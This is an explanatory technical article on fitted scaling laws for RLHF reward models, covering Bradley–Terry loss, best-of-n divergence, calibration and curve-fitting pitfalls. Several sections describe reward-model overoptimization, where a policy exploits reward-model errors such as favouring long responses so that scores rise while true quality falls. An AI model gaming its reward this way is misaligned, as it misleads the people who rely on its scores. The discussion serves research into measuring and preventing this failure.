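# Fitted scaling laws for reward and preference models

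## Reward models, comparisons and what a scaling law states

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use the scores to train a language model to give responses that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A scaling law for reward models is an equation, fitted to a set of training runs, that relates the quality of the scores to the resources used in training. Researchers took the idea from language modelling, where such equations had held over many orders of magnitude, and since 2020 they have tried it on reward models trained with labels from people, other models and forum votes.

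### From language model to reward model

A language model processes text from left to right as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point, and a final layer converts this vector into a prediction of the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a linear layer that has a single output, called the scalar head. They feed in the prompt followed by the response and take the output at the last token, because only the hidden state at that position encodes the whole response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) added a randomly initialized head to a model already fine-tuned to write summaries. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially the same construction as typical.

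The output of the head has no natural unit. It gets one from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, in which every item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon's group, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

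Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5, and the labeler chose A. The difference is 1, so the model's probability for the observed label is σ(1) = 0.731 and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeler had chosen B, the probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, whichever response the labeler chose. A model with an average loss of 0.693 on comparisons held out from training therefore predicts no better than a coin flip. Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The choice between loss and accuracy affects which curve fits.

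Even a perfect reward model would not bring the loss to zero, because people disagree. If 80 of 100 labelers would choose A, the best prediction is 0.8, and the average loss at that prediction is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50. Disagreement on this scale is normal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

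### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

A trained reward model has two main uses. Both act on a policy, the language model that writes the responses. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score; no weights change. Reinforcement learning does change the policy's weights, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Stiennon's group used the following reward for a response y to a prompt x:

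R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The fraction compares the probability of the response under the current policy π with its probability under the starting policy π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

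The second reason matters because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. The same group trained policies against an early reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. This regime, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, is called overoptimization.

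The amount of optimization, plotted on the horizontal axis, is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. This is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses y that the optimized policy writes to prompts x. It is zero at the start and grows as the optimized policy gives more probability to responses that the starting policy would seldom have written. KL divergence measures the change in the policy directly, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The number of training steps is a poor substitute because one step can change the policy a little or a lot, depending on the learning rate.

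For best-of-n there is a formula that requires no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, we give each response a percentile u between 0 and 1, based on how its score ranks under the starting policy. The percentile of a single draw has density 1, and that of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n responses, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is 1.4 nats for best-of-10 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, so best-of-n stays close to the starting policy in practice.

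The argument treats percentiles as continuous, which assumes that no two of the n samples are identical. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. Its counterexample to equality is a policy with two equally likely responses. As n grows, the better response wins almost every time and the divergence levels off at ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is a good approximation when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. At n = 1,000, this requires every response to have a probability well under one in a million, which is plausible for a paragraph of prose but false for a yes-or-no answer.

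In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes still add to the divergence. KL divergence is therefore a bad measure for comparing the amount of optimization between two methods, though it is a fair one within a single method.

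### The form and origin of scaling laws

The standard form for a single resource is

L(N) = E + A/N^a

L is the loss on held-out data, N is the resource (here the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the network), and E, A and a are constants that the researcher estimates from training runs. E is the loss floor, which would remain even with unlimited resources. The rest of the loss, A/N^a, is avoidable, and under the law each doubling of N multiplies it by the same factor, 2^−a. With a = 0.25, doubling N removes about 16% of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes a sixteenfold increase in N. For a reward model, the floor comes from disagreement among labelers, and the coin-flip loss of 0.693 is a practical ceiling. In the 80-to-20 example above, the whole curve has to fit between 0.50 and 0.69.

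In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established how loss scales in next-token prediction. They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, training tokens and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Their equations allowed loss to approach zero, though they noted that the curves must flatten eventually.

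Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and added the floor, together with a second term for the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann's group interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, the A term as the shortfall of a finite network, and the B term as the shortfall from finite training. Their fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Under Kaplan's equations, ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann's group concluded that both should grow in about equal proportion, or roughly threefold each. They traced part of the disagreement to the 2020 runs, which used one token count and one learning-rate schedule for every model, so the fitted exponents depend on how researchers train the models in the sweep. To test their conclusion,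 they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The constants also depend on how the equation is fitted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published figure and refitted the same equation. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37, because the original optimizer had stopped too early. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97, a difference of under 3%. But the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refitted ones about 20.

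### Parameters, comparisons and compute

For reward models, the number of comparisons takes the place of the number of training tokens, but comparisons vary in how much information they add. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap so heavily in content that when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking surely carry less information than 36 from separate prompts, so two studies with the same number of comparisons may not have the same amount of information to train on.

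Compute is even more ambiguous, because almost all reward models start from a pretrained network. Comparisons alone could not teach a network English, since each label carries at most one bit of information and labels are slow to collect. The roughly 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon's group released took thousands of labeler hours. Pretraining on ordinary text teaches the network to read the prompt and the response, so the comparisons only have to teach it which responses people favour.

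A compute exponent means little unless the reader knows whether "compute" includes pretraining. Suppose a model of 7 billion parameters is pretrained on a trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on 100,000 comparisons, each with two sequences of 500 tokens. By Kaplan's estimate of about six operations per parameter per token, pretraining takes about 4 × 10²² operations and fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10¹⁸, ten thousand times less. Using ten times as many comparisons would increase total compute by less than 0.1% if pretraining is included, but tenfold if only fine-tuning is counted. Parameter counts have a related problem, since a larger pretrained model is usually also a better language model, and a sweep over sizes measures both advantages together.

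### What the laws are for, and what counts as one

The first practical use is budgeting. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that small experiments predict the performance of larger models and so help developers allocate resources. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more labels or a larger reward model, and can mostly calculate which to choose given an exponent for each. The law leaves out some practical considerations. The InstructGPT team chose 6-billion-parameter reward models partly to save compute and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

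The other use is to predict how far a policy can be optimized against a given reward model before its true quality drops, which was the aim of Gao and colleagues. Measuring true quality at many levels of optimization would have required more human labels than they could afford, so they used a large fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers.

Both uses need a fitted law, but much of the literature offers only an observed trend. A trend describes completed runs, such as accuracy rising with size across seven models. A fitted law predicts the loss at a size that nobody has trained yet, and a close fit to existing points is weak evidence that this prediction is accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's equation describes the runs it was fitted to well, but predicts held-out runs less accurately as their compute moves further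 from that of the fitted runs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), two rival curves for the benefit of more comparisons fit almost equally well, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.992 and 0.990. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) estimates six coefficients from sixteen configurations. It presents its equations as a summary of the sweep, not as a universal law, because the grid is sparse and the analysis includes no uncertainty from repeated runs.

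The design of the sweep matters as much as the fit. In a within-family sweep, the researcher changes model size and holds the architecture, pretraining recipe and comparison data fixed. Wang and colleagues did this with the Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, training them all on the same pool of about 15 million pairs with the same learning rate and batch size. Published reward models from different developers differ in all of these respects. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and scored it on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. It scored 69.0 with pairs from Quora, 77.0 with Reddit and 84.4 with StackExchange. A researcher who fits a curve to unrelated models could easily mistake differences of that kind for the effect of size.

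## Which measure of reward-model performance to fit

To fit a scaling law, a researcher needs one performance number for each reward model in the sweep. This can be accuracy or Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons. It can also come from using the reward model, either to select responses that people or a gold reward model then score, or to train a policy whose quality is then measured. These measures can give different results for the same reward models, so whether a scaling trend appears can depend on which measure the researcher fits.

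### Label noise limits both accuracy and loss

Accuracy is the usual choice because, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains, it requires only preference labels and no access to the true reward. Loss can be computed from the same labels, and researchers can use one test set for every reward model in the sweep.

Noise in those labels puts a ceiling on accuracy and a floor under loss. Suppose that in every pair, people prefer one of the two responses with probability 0.75. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly will match the label 75% of the time, and no model can beat that on average. The lowest possible loss comes from predicting exactly 0.75 for the better response:

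−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562

On such a test set, a reward model with 74% accuracy has almost nothing left to learn about the ranking.

Test sets with the same accuracy ceiling can have different loss floors. If people agree unanimously on half of the pairs in another test set and split evenly on the rest, the best possible accuracy is again 75%, but the loss floor is only half of 0.693, or 0.347. With a ceiling of 75%, the floor can be anywhere from 0.347 to 0.562, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

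Researchers seldom know the accuracy ceiling, but they can bound it using how often labelers agree. Two labelers who each independently pick the better response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs are equally hard, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers implies p = 0.836, so a perfect reward model would reach 83.6% accuracy. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling is 72.6%, the same as the agreement rate. A reward model can therefore agree with labelers more often than they agree with one another, so a higher rate doesn't by itself indicate a flaw in the test.

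Some test sets avoid much of the noise by using responses that are either right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly pairs one correct response with three incorrect ones, which also lowers the random-guessing score from 50% to 25%. The best reward model tested scored 84.1. But correctness is only part of what people prefer, so a curve fitted to such a test set describes a narrower ability.

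### Calibration and recalibration

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Loss also depends on the margin, the size of the score difference. If a reward model is right on a share a of pairs and all its margins have the same size m, then

loss = ln(1 + e^−m) + (1 − a)·m

Every pair contributes the first term, and every wrongly ranked pair also adds m. For a model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, where it equals 0.611. The logistic function turns this margin into a probability of 0.70, which matches the model's accuracy, so the margins are calibrated.

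If every margin is instead 3, the model's probability for its favoured response becomes 0.95. It is still right on 70% of pairs, but its loss is 0.949, far worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip. If training stretches the margins in this way without changing the ranking, loss rises while accuracy stays flat. Loss can even rise while accuracy improves. With margins of 3, a model that is right on 75% of pairs has a loss of 0.799, well above the calibrated model's 0.611.

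Recalibration removes the effect of a wrong scale by multiplying all scores by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss on a set of labelled comparisons. In the example, a constant of 0.28 shrinks the margins from 3 to 0.85 and brings the loss back to 0.611. The order of the scores does not change, so accuracy and best-of-n selections stay the same. A constant of zero would give the coin-flip loss of 0.693, so the recalibrated loss cannot exceed that value on the comparisons used to choose the constant.

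Gao and colleagues always labeled the response that the gold reward model scored higher as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly equal, so the labels carried no information about the gold model's confidence. To correct for this, they recalibrated each proxy after the experiments by rescaling it to minimize its loss on soft labels, which express that confidence as probabilities.

The problem is worse when the test set comes from a different distribution. During training, the model learns margins whose size depends on how predictable the training labels are. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs like those it trained on will learn margins of about 2.2. If it matches only 70% of the labels on another test set, its loss there is 0.765 at the original scale and 0.611 after recalibration. Further training that makes the model more confident on familiar pairs can raise its loss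 on the other test set even if its accuracy there does not fall.

In the WorldPM study, Wang and colleagues trained on StackExchange votes and tracked the uncalibrated loss on twelve test sets from other sources. On some subjective sets, the loss rose with training. Refitting the reward scale in a side analysis of response style lowered the losses, but more training still brought no improvement on the subjective sets. The reward scale therefore explains at most part of the rise.

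### What it costs to measure results after optimization

Held-out comparisons contain few responses that exploit a reward model's errors, so accuracy and loss on them give only indirect evidence of robustness to optimization. Best-of-1,000 sampling selects the response that the reward model scores highest, so it will pick out responses that exploit those errors if the policy produces them. The score that people or a gold reward model give the selected responses therefore measures robustness directly.

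This measure is expensive with human judges because each reward model selects different responses at each level of optimization, and all of them need new labels. Estimating a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 labels. Eight reward models at ten levels of optimization would take 200,000, about three times the number of comparisons that Stiennon's group released. Scoring the responses with a gold reward model avoids this expense but misses any difference between the gold model's scores and human judgement.

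*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes evaluating a reward model by training a policy on it as expensive and noisy, and notes that nobody knows how much the result depends on the choice of algorithm, network, compute and other settings. People also supply both the training signal and the final evaluation, so a mistake they make consistently will go unnoticed.

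Policy quality can also saturate early. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality, roughly matching a comparison model at 60.3. Reward models from other lineages did worse, for reasons discussed below. A curve fitted to policy quality for the shared-lineage models would have been nearly flat over a range in which accuracy rose by almost 19 points.

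Results also vary with the choice of judge. When Wang's group used their 72-billion-parameter reward model for best-of-256 selection, the results peaked after 0.6 million training pairs on Alpaca Eval but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard. In both benchmarks, a language model judges the responses. The reward model checkpoints were the same, so the difference comes from how the two judges score responses. Alpaca Eval's scores rose strongly with response length.

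### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

If held-out loss determined the score after optimization, researchers could fit loss against the numbers of parameters and comparisons, measure the relation between loss and gold score once, and predict the gold score for combinations that nobody had trained. Gao and colleagues tested a hypothesis of this kind, that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

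"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares the validation loss of proxy reward models, trained at all combinations of several model sizes and dataset sizes, with the gold score of their best-of-1,000 selections. It describes the result as only "weak evidence" for the hypothesis that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. The comparison covers one method at a single level of optimization, about 5.9 nats. Two proxies with equal gold scores there might score differently under reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further. All the proxies also learned from the same gold reward model, so the comparison does not test whether the source of the labels matters.

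### Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked at accuracy instead. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 gold–proxy pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the following ratio:

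(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* the policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means that optimizing against the proxy raised the gold score as much as optimizing against the gold model did. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different gains.

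A simple model shows what a tight relation would look like. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let d be the gold score's share of the proxy's variance. For every point that optimization adds to the proxy score, it then adds d points to the gold score on average. Wen's group computed the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form. Between two random responses, the gold and proxy score differences are jointly normal with correlation √d, so they have the same sign with probability

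accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

An accuracy of 60% against the gold ranking corresponds to d = 0.10, 75% to d = 0.50, and 90% to d = 0.90. In this model, accuracy determines how much of the apparent gain is real, and the gold score never falls.

The experiments departed from this. With the reward model trained on unflipped labels as gold, gold scores hardly fell under heavy best-of-n optimization. With the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped as gold, they fell for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. The researchers therefore could not predict from accuracy alone when overoptimization would set in. The design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is, since the reward models differ mainly in random label errors. A reward model that is too small can make systematic errors, such as favouring long responses, and a policy can exploit these much more easily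 than random ones.

Wen and colleagues also tested expected calibration error, the average gap between a reward model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The best-of-n result is unsurprising, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes calibration but not which response is selected. These low correlations are a good reason to recalibrate before using loss as a predictor, since miscalibration adds to the loss but has little bearing on the result. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that overlooked calibration problems may contribute to the poor match between benchmark scores and trained policies. Wen's PPO result gives that suggestion little support, at least for reward models that differ by random label noise.

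The composition of the test set made some difference. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The most informative pairs for PPO combined a highly ranked response with a middling one, while pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better for best-of-n. Wen's group attribute this to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, so the reward model's ranking of those responses matters most.

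Malik's group found a closer relation using far more reward models, 113 in all. The group used each one to choose among 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter policy on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average benchmark accuracy had a Pearson (linear) correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on the tasks. The models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and most of the tasks, like the benchmark, have right answers.

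### Accuracy is a weaker guide to trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. They had nine well-known reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned each reward model's scores into a set of comparisons and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on pairs of responses. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes on matchups among these policies and three unmodified models.

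Accuracy on human comparisons predicted the resulting ratings better than any other measure tested, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when a low quantile of each reward model's accuracy across prompt categories replaced the average. The suggested explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole language models in the right order had almost no correlation with the ratings, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

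With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation, and selecting the best of many measures also biases the correlation upward. Frick and colleagues say they limited the experiment to nine models because of cost, and they caution that the results may not hold for PPO or other starting policies.

Their ratings also give reason for caution when fitting policy quality against reward-model size, because larger reward models sometimes produced worse policies. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was slightly more accurate than the 7-billion one on questions with verifiable answers (63% against 60%), but its policy was rated lower (1173 against 1204). The largest reward model in the experiment, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy of the nine, at 1172. Both policies were rated below the unmodified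 starting model, which was rated 1178.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mechanism for such reversals. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in score between the responses a policy writes. If a reward model gives all of these responses nearly the same score, the gradient almost vanishes, however accurately the model ranks them. They call the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound tenfold.

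To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on different mixtures of data. They built a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores while preserving their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and very low variance. After one pass of training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and the researchers note that it need not appear in other collections of reward models. The result also applies to early training. Over a longer run, ranking errors matter more, and the true reward can level off or fall.

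Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In a further experiment with several starting policies and four public reward models, the best reward model changed from policy to policy. Malik's group found a related effect: performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a model outside the policy's lineage, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct worked poorly for training a policy from the Tulu family, although the 8-billion-parameter versions of both derive from the same base model. A within-family sweep can hold lineage constant, but a curve fitted to its policies still describes one combination of reward model family and starting policy. These limits do not apply to best-of-n, for which Razin's group prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

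Two studies from 2026 again find that benchmark accuracy is only weakly correlated with policy quality. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out a judgement before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained with them, while a measure that also required sound reasoning behind the verdict reached 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) concerns the preferences of individual users. The best of the three benchmarks it compares had Spearman correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, so best-of-n was no easier to predict than reinforcement learning in this study.

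*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also proposes a measure, based on the reward model's internal representations. It uses six probing tasks, each for a different dimension of preference, and reports that the probing results correlate strongly with the performance of the aligned language models. Nobody has yet shown that this measure, or the reasoning-based one, follows a scaling law.

### Matching the measure to the question

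Recalibrated loss on held-out comparisons is the best measure to fit for studying how much a reward model learns from more parameters or more comparisons. It has a floor with a clear meaning, and it improves whenever the model's probabilities improve, even on pairs the model already ranks correctly, while accuracy changes only when a pair switches order. The test comparisons should come from the training distribution. On any other test set, researchers should report raw loss, recalibrated loss and accuracy together, because differences between their trends show whether the ranking or only the scale of the rewards has changed.

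Accuracy is the better measure for choosing among finished reward models from different developers, especially for best-of-n, because their score scales are not comparable. The test responses should resemble those the policy will write.

At present, finding out how far a policy can be optimized before its true quality falls requires scoring the optimized responses. The evidence that reward models with equal loss are equally robust is too weak to justify using loss instead, and Wen et al. found different amounts of overoptimization among reward models with similar accuracy. Human labels are expensive at this scale, so in practice a gold reward model scores the responses, with human labels at a few points as a check.

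The performance of a policy trained against the reward model is a poor choice for the vertical axis of a scaling law, because it depends on the starting policy and the algorithm, and it can stop improving while the reward model is still getting better. It is the right test for a developer about to use a reward model in a particular training run.

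## Which curve to fit and how to test it

A sweep over model sizes or numbers of comparisons yields a handful of points, and several different curves usually pass close to all of them. But these curves diverge for larger reward models, which are the ones a developer wants to predict.

### The curves in use

For accuracy, the usual choice is a log-linear trend, in which every doubling of a resource adds the same number of percentage points. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They gave this rough fit for their helpfulness comparisons:

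accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(N/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds 0.5. In base 10 the gains are less than half as large.

A trend of this kind must eventually fail, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With natural logarithms and 10¹¹ parameters, the formula reaches 100% at about ten trillion comparisons. Label noise would make the trend fail much sooner. If the ceiling were 83.6%, the higher of the two estimates for InstructGPT's labelers, the formula would cross it at about 180 million comparisons, only twelve times the number of pairs in the WorldPM study.

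A log-linear trend is safer for measures with no upper limit, such as Elo ratings, which express win rates as rating differences. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* fits one to the Elo ratings of trained policies. For reward models that output only a verdict, each doubling in size goes with a gain of 136 Elo points.

The simplest candidate for loss is a pure power law, L = A/N^a, with no floor. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* fits L = 0.9·N^−0.0425 to five reward models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, trained to recognize which responses come from the same language model. The law predicts that loss approaches zero as N grows, which cannot be exactly right because two language models sometimes write the same response, and no reward model could then tell them apart. The law also reaches the coin-flip loss of 0.693 at about 470 parameters and exceeds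 it below that.

Adding a floor, L = E + A/N^a, corrects the curve at large N, but it still rises without limit at small N. Real reward models stay near the coin-flip loss until they have enough parameters or comparisons to learn anything. *Slice Tuner* (2020), a framework for deciding which training data to collect, calls this the small-data region, where a model can only make "best guess" predictions. Gao and colleagues found such a threshold at about 2,000 comparisons. They also excluded two reward models with under 3 million parameters from their fits because both were near chance and off the trend.

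Breaks can also occur in the middle of a sweep. When Bai's group trained on the summarization comparisons from Stiennon's group, behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they found it difficult to formulate simple predictions. They suggest that the break may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. A broken power law can describe such data with one exponent before the break and another after it. This adds at least two constants, the position of the break and the second exponent. With a floor, the curve has at least five constants, enough to pass through almost any five points exactly.

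A joint law gives loss as a function of both the number of model parameters, N, and the number of training comparisons, D. The usual form is Hoffmann's equation, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with comparisons in place of tokens. If D stays fixed while N grows, loss levels off at E + B/D^β, so the floor found by varying only model size includes the loss from having too few comparisons. A researcher who attributes the whole floor to disagreement among labelers will overestimate that disagreement.

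### Fitting the constants

Taking logarithms turns a pure power law into a straight line, log L = log A − a log N, and ordinary linear regression then gives both constants. This does not work for a curve with a floor E, because the researcher would have to subtract E from every loss before taking logarithms, and E is unknown. Nonlinear least squares instead searches numerically for the values of E, A and a that minimize the sum of squared errors.

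For any trial exponent a, the curve is linear in N^−a, so linear regression gives the best-fitting E and A. Repeating this for a range of exponents and plotting the remaining error shows how well the data determine the exponent. If the error hardly changes between 0.05 and 0.15, the data barely distinguish a published value of 0.09 from any other value in that range.

Points also differ in reliability. *Slice Tuner* averages five fitted curves and weights each point by the size of its training set, because losses from small sets vary more. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020), which studies image classifiers, weights each point by the inverse of its estimated variance. It also adjusts for the number of repeated runs, so that a dataset size with many runs does not dominate the fit.

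Error bars have to cover noise from both the finite test set and training. A reward model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 comparisons, as large as the gain from three doublings of parameters in Bai's fit. Testing every reward model on the same comparisons cancels part of this error. Training adds noise because the result depends on random choices such as the order of the data and the initial weights of the scalar head. Measuring this noise requires repeated runs with different random seeds.

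Reusing the same comparisons across dataset sizes can hide some of this noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds comparisons in a fixed order, from 600 up to 300,000, so each dataset contains all the smaller ones. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but it also correlates the errors of neighbouring points, so the curve will look smoother than one from independently drawn datasets.

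The best test of a fitted curve is how well it predicts runs left out of the fit. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* leaves out one dataset size at a time. A single power law with a floor usually predicted the missing size better than the alternatives. Leaving out a middle size only tests interpolation, so a developer planning a larger run should leave out the largest sizes.

A test of a curve is also stronger evidence when the researcher chose the curve's form before seeing the test data. Gao's group chose their equation for the gold score under best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The equation predicted the new points well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and extended the curve to the rest, but they had already seen the full runs when they chose the equation. That is weaker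 evidence, although it still helped them reject a rival form that extrapolated much worse.

### Why a high R² is weak evidence

When loss falls steadily across a sweep, almost any falling curve explains most of the variance and so has a high R².

If five models have sizes evenly spaced on a log scale from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and their losses lie exactly on L = 0.9·N^−0.0425, a straight line in log N fits them with an R² of 0.9996, even though it is the wrong form. A straight line in √N has an R² of 0.95 and predicts a loss of zero at 47 billion parameters.

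The real fit had an R² of 0.9886. If the five models were spaced in this way, the points lay about 0.002 from the curve on average. That is far more than the difference between the power law and the straight line in log N, so the data are too scattered to show which is correct.

Curves for the number of comparisons, D, are also hard to tell apart. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* prefers √(log D) to log D for the peak gold score. If we scale the two functions to agree at both ends of the paper's range of D, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, a paired statistical test favoured the square root for reward models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but could not distinguish the two functions at 0.6 billion. With noisy labels at 0.6 billion, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better.

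### The same data with three different exponents

A floor makes the problem worse, because a higher floor can compensate for a larger exponent. The table compares three curves that agree at 50 million and 1 billion parameters:

- no floor: 0.9·N^−0.0425
- floor of 0.2: 0.2 + 1.022·N^−0.0857
- floor of 0.3: 0.3 + 2.794·N^−0.1759

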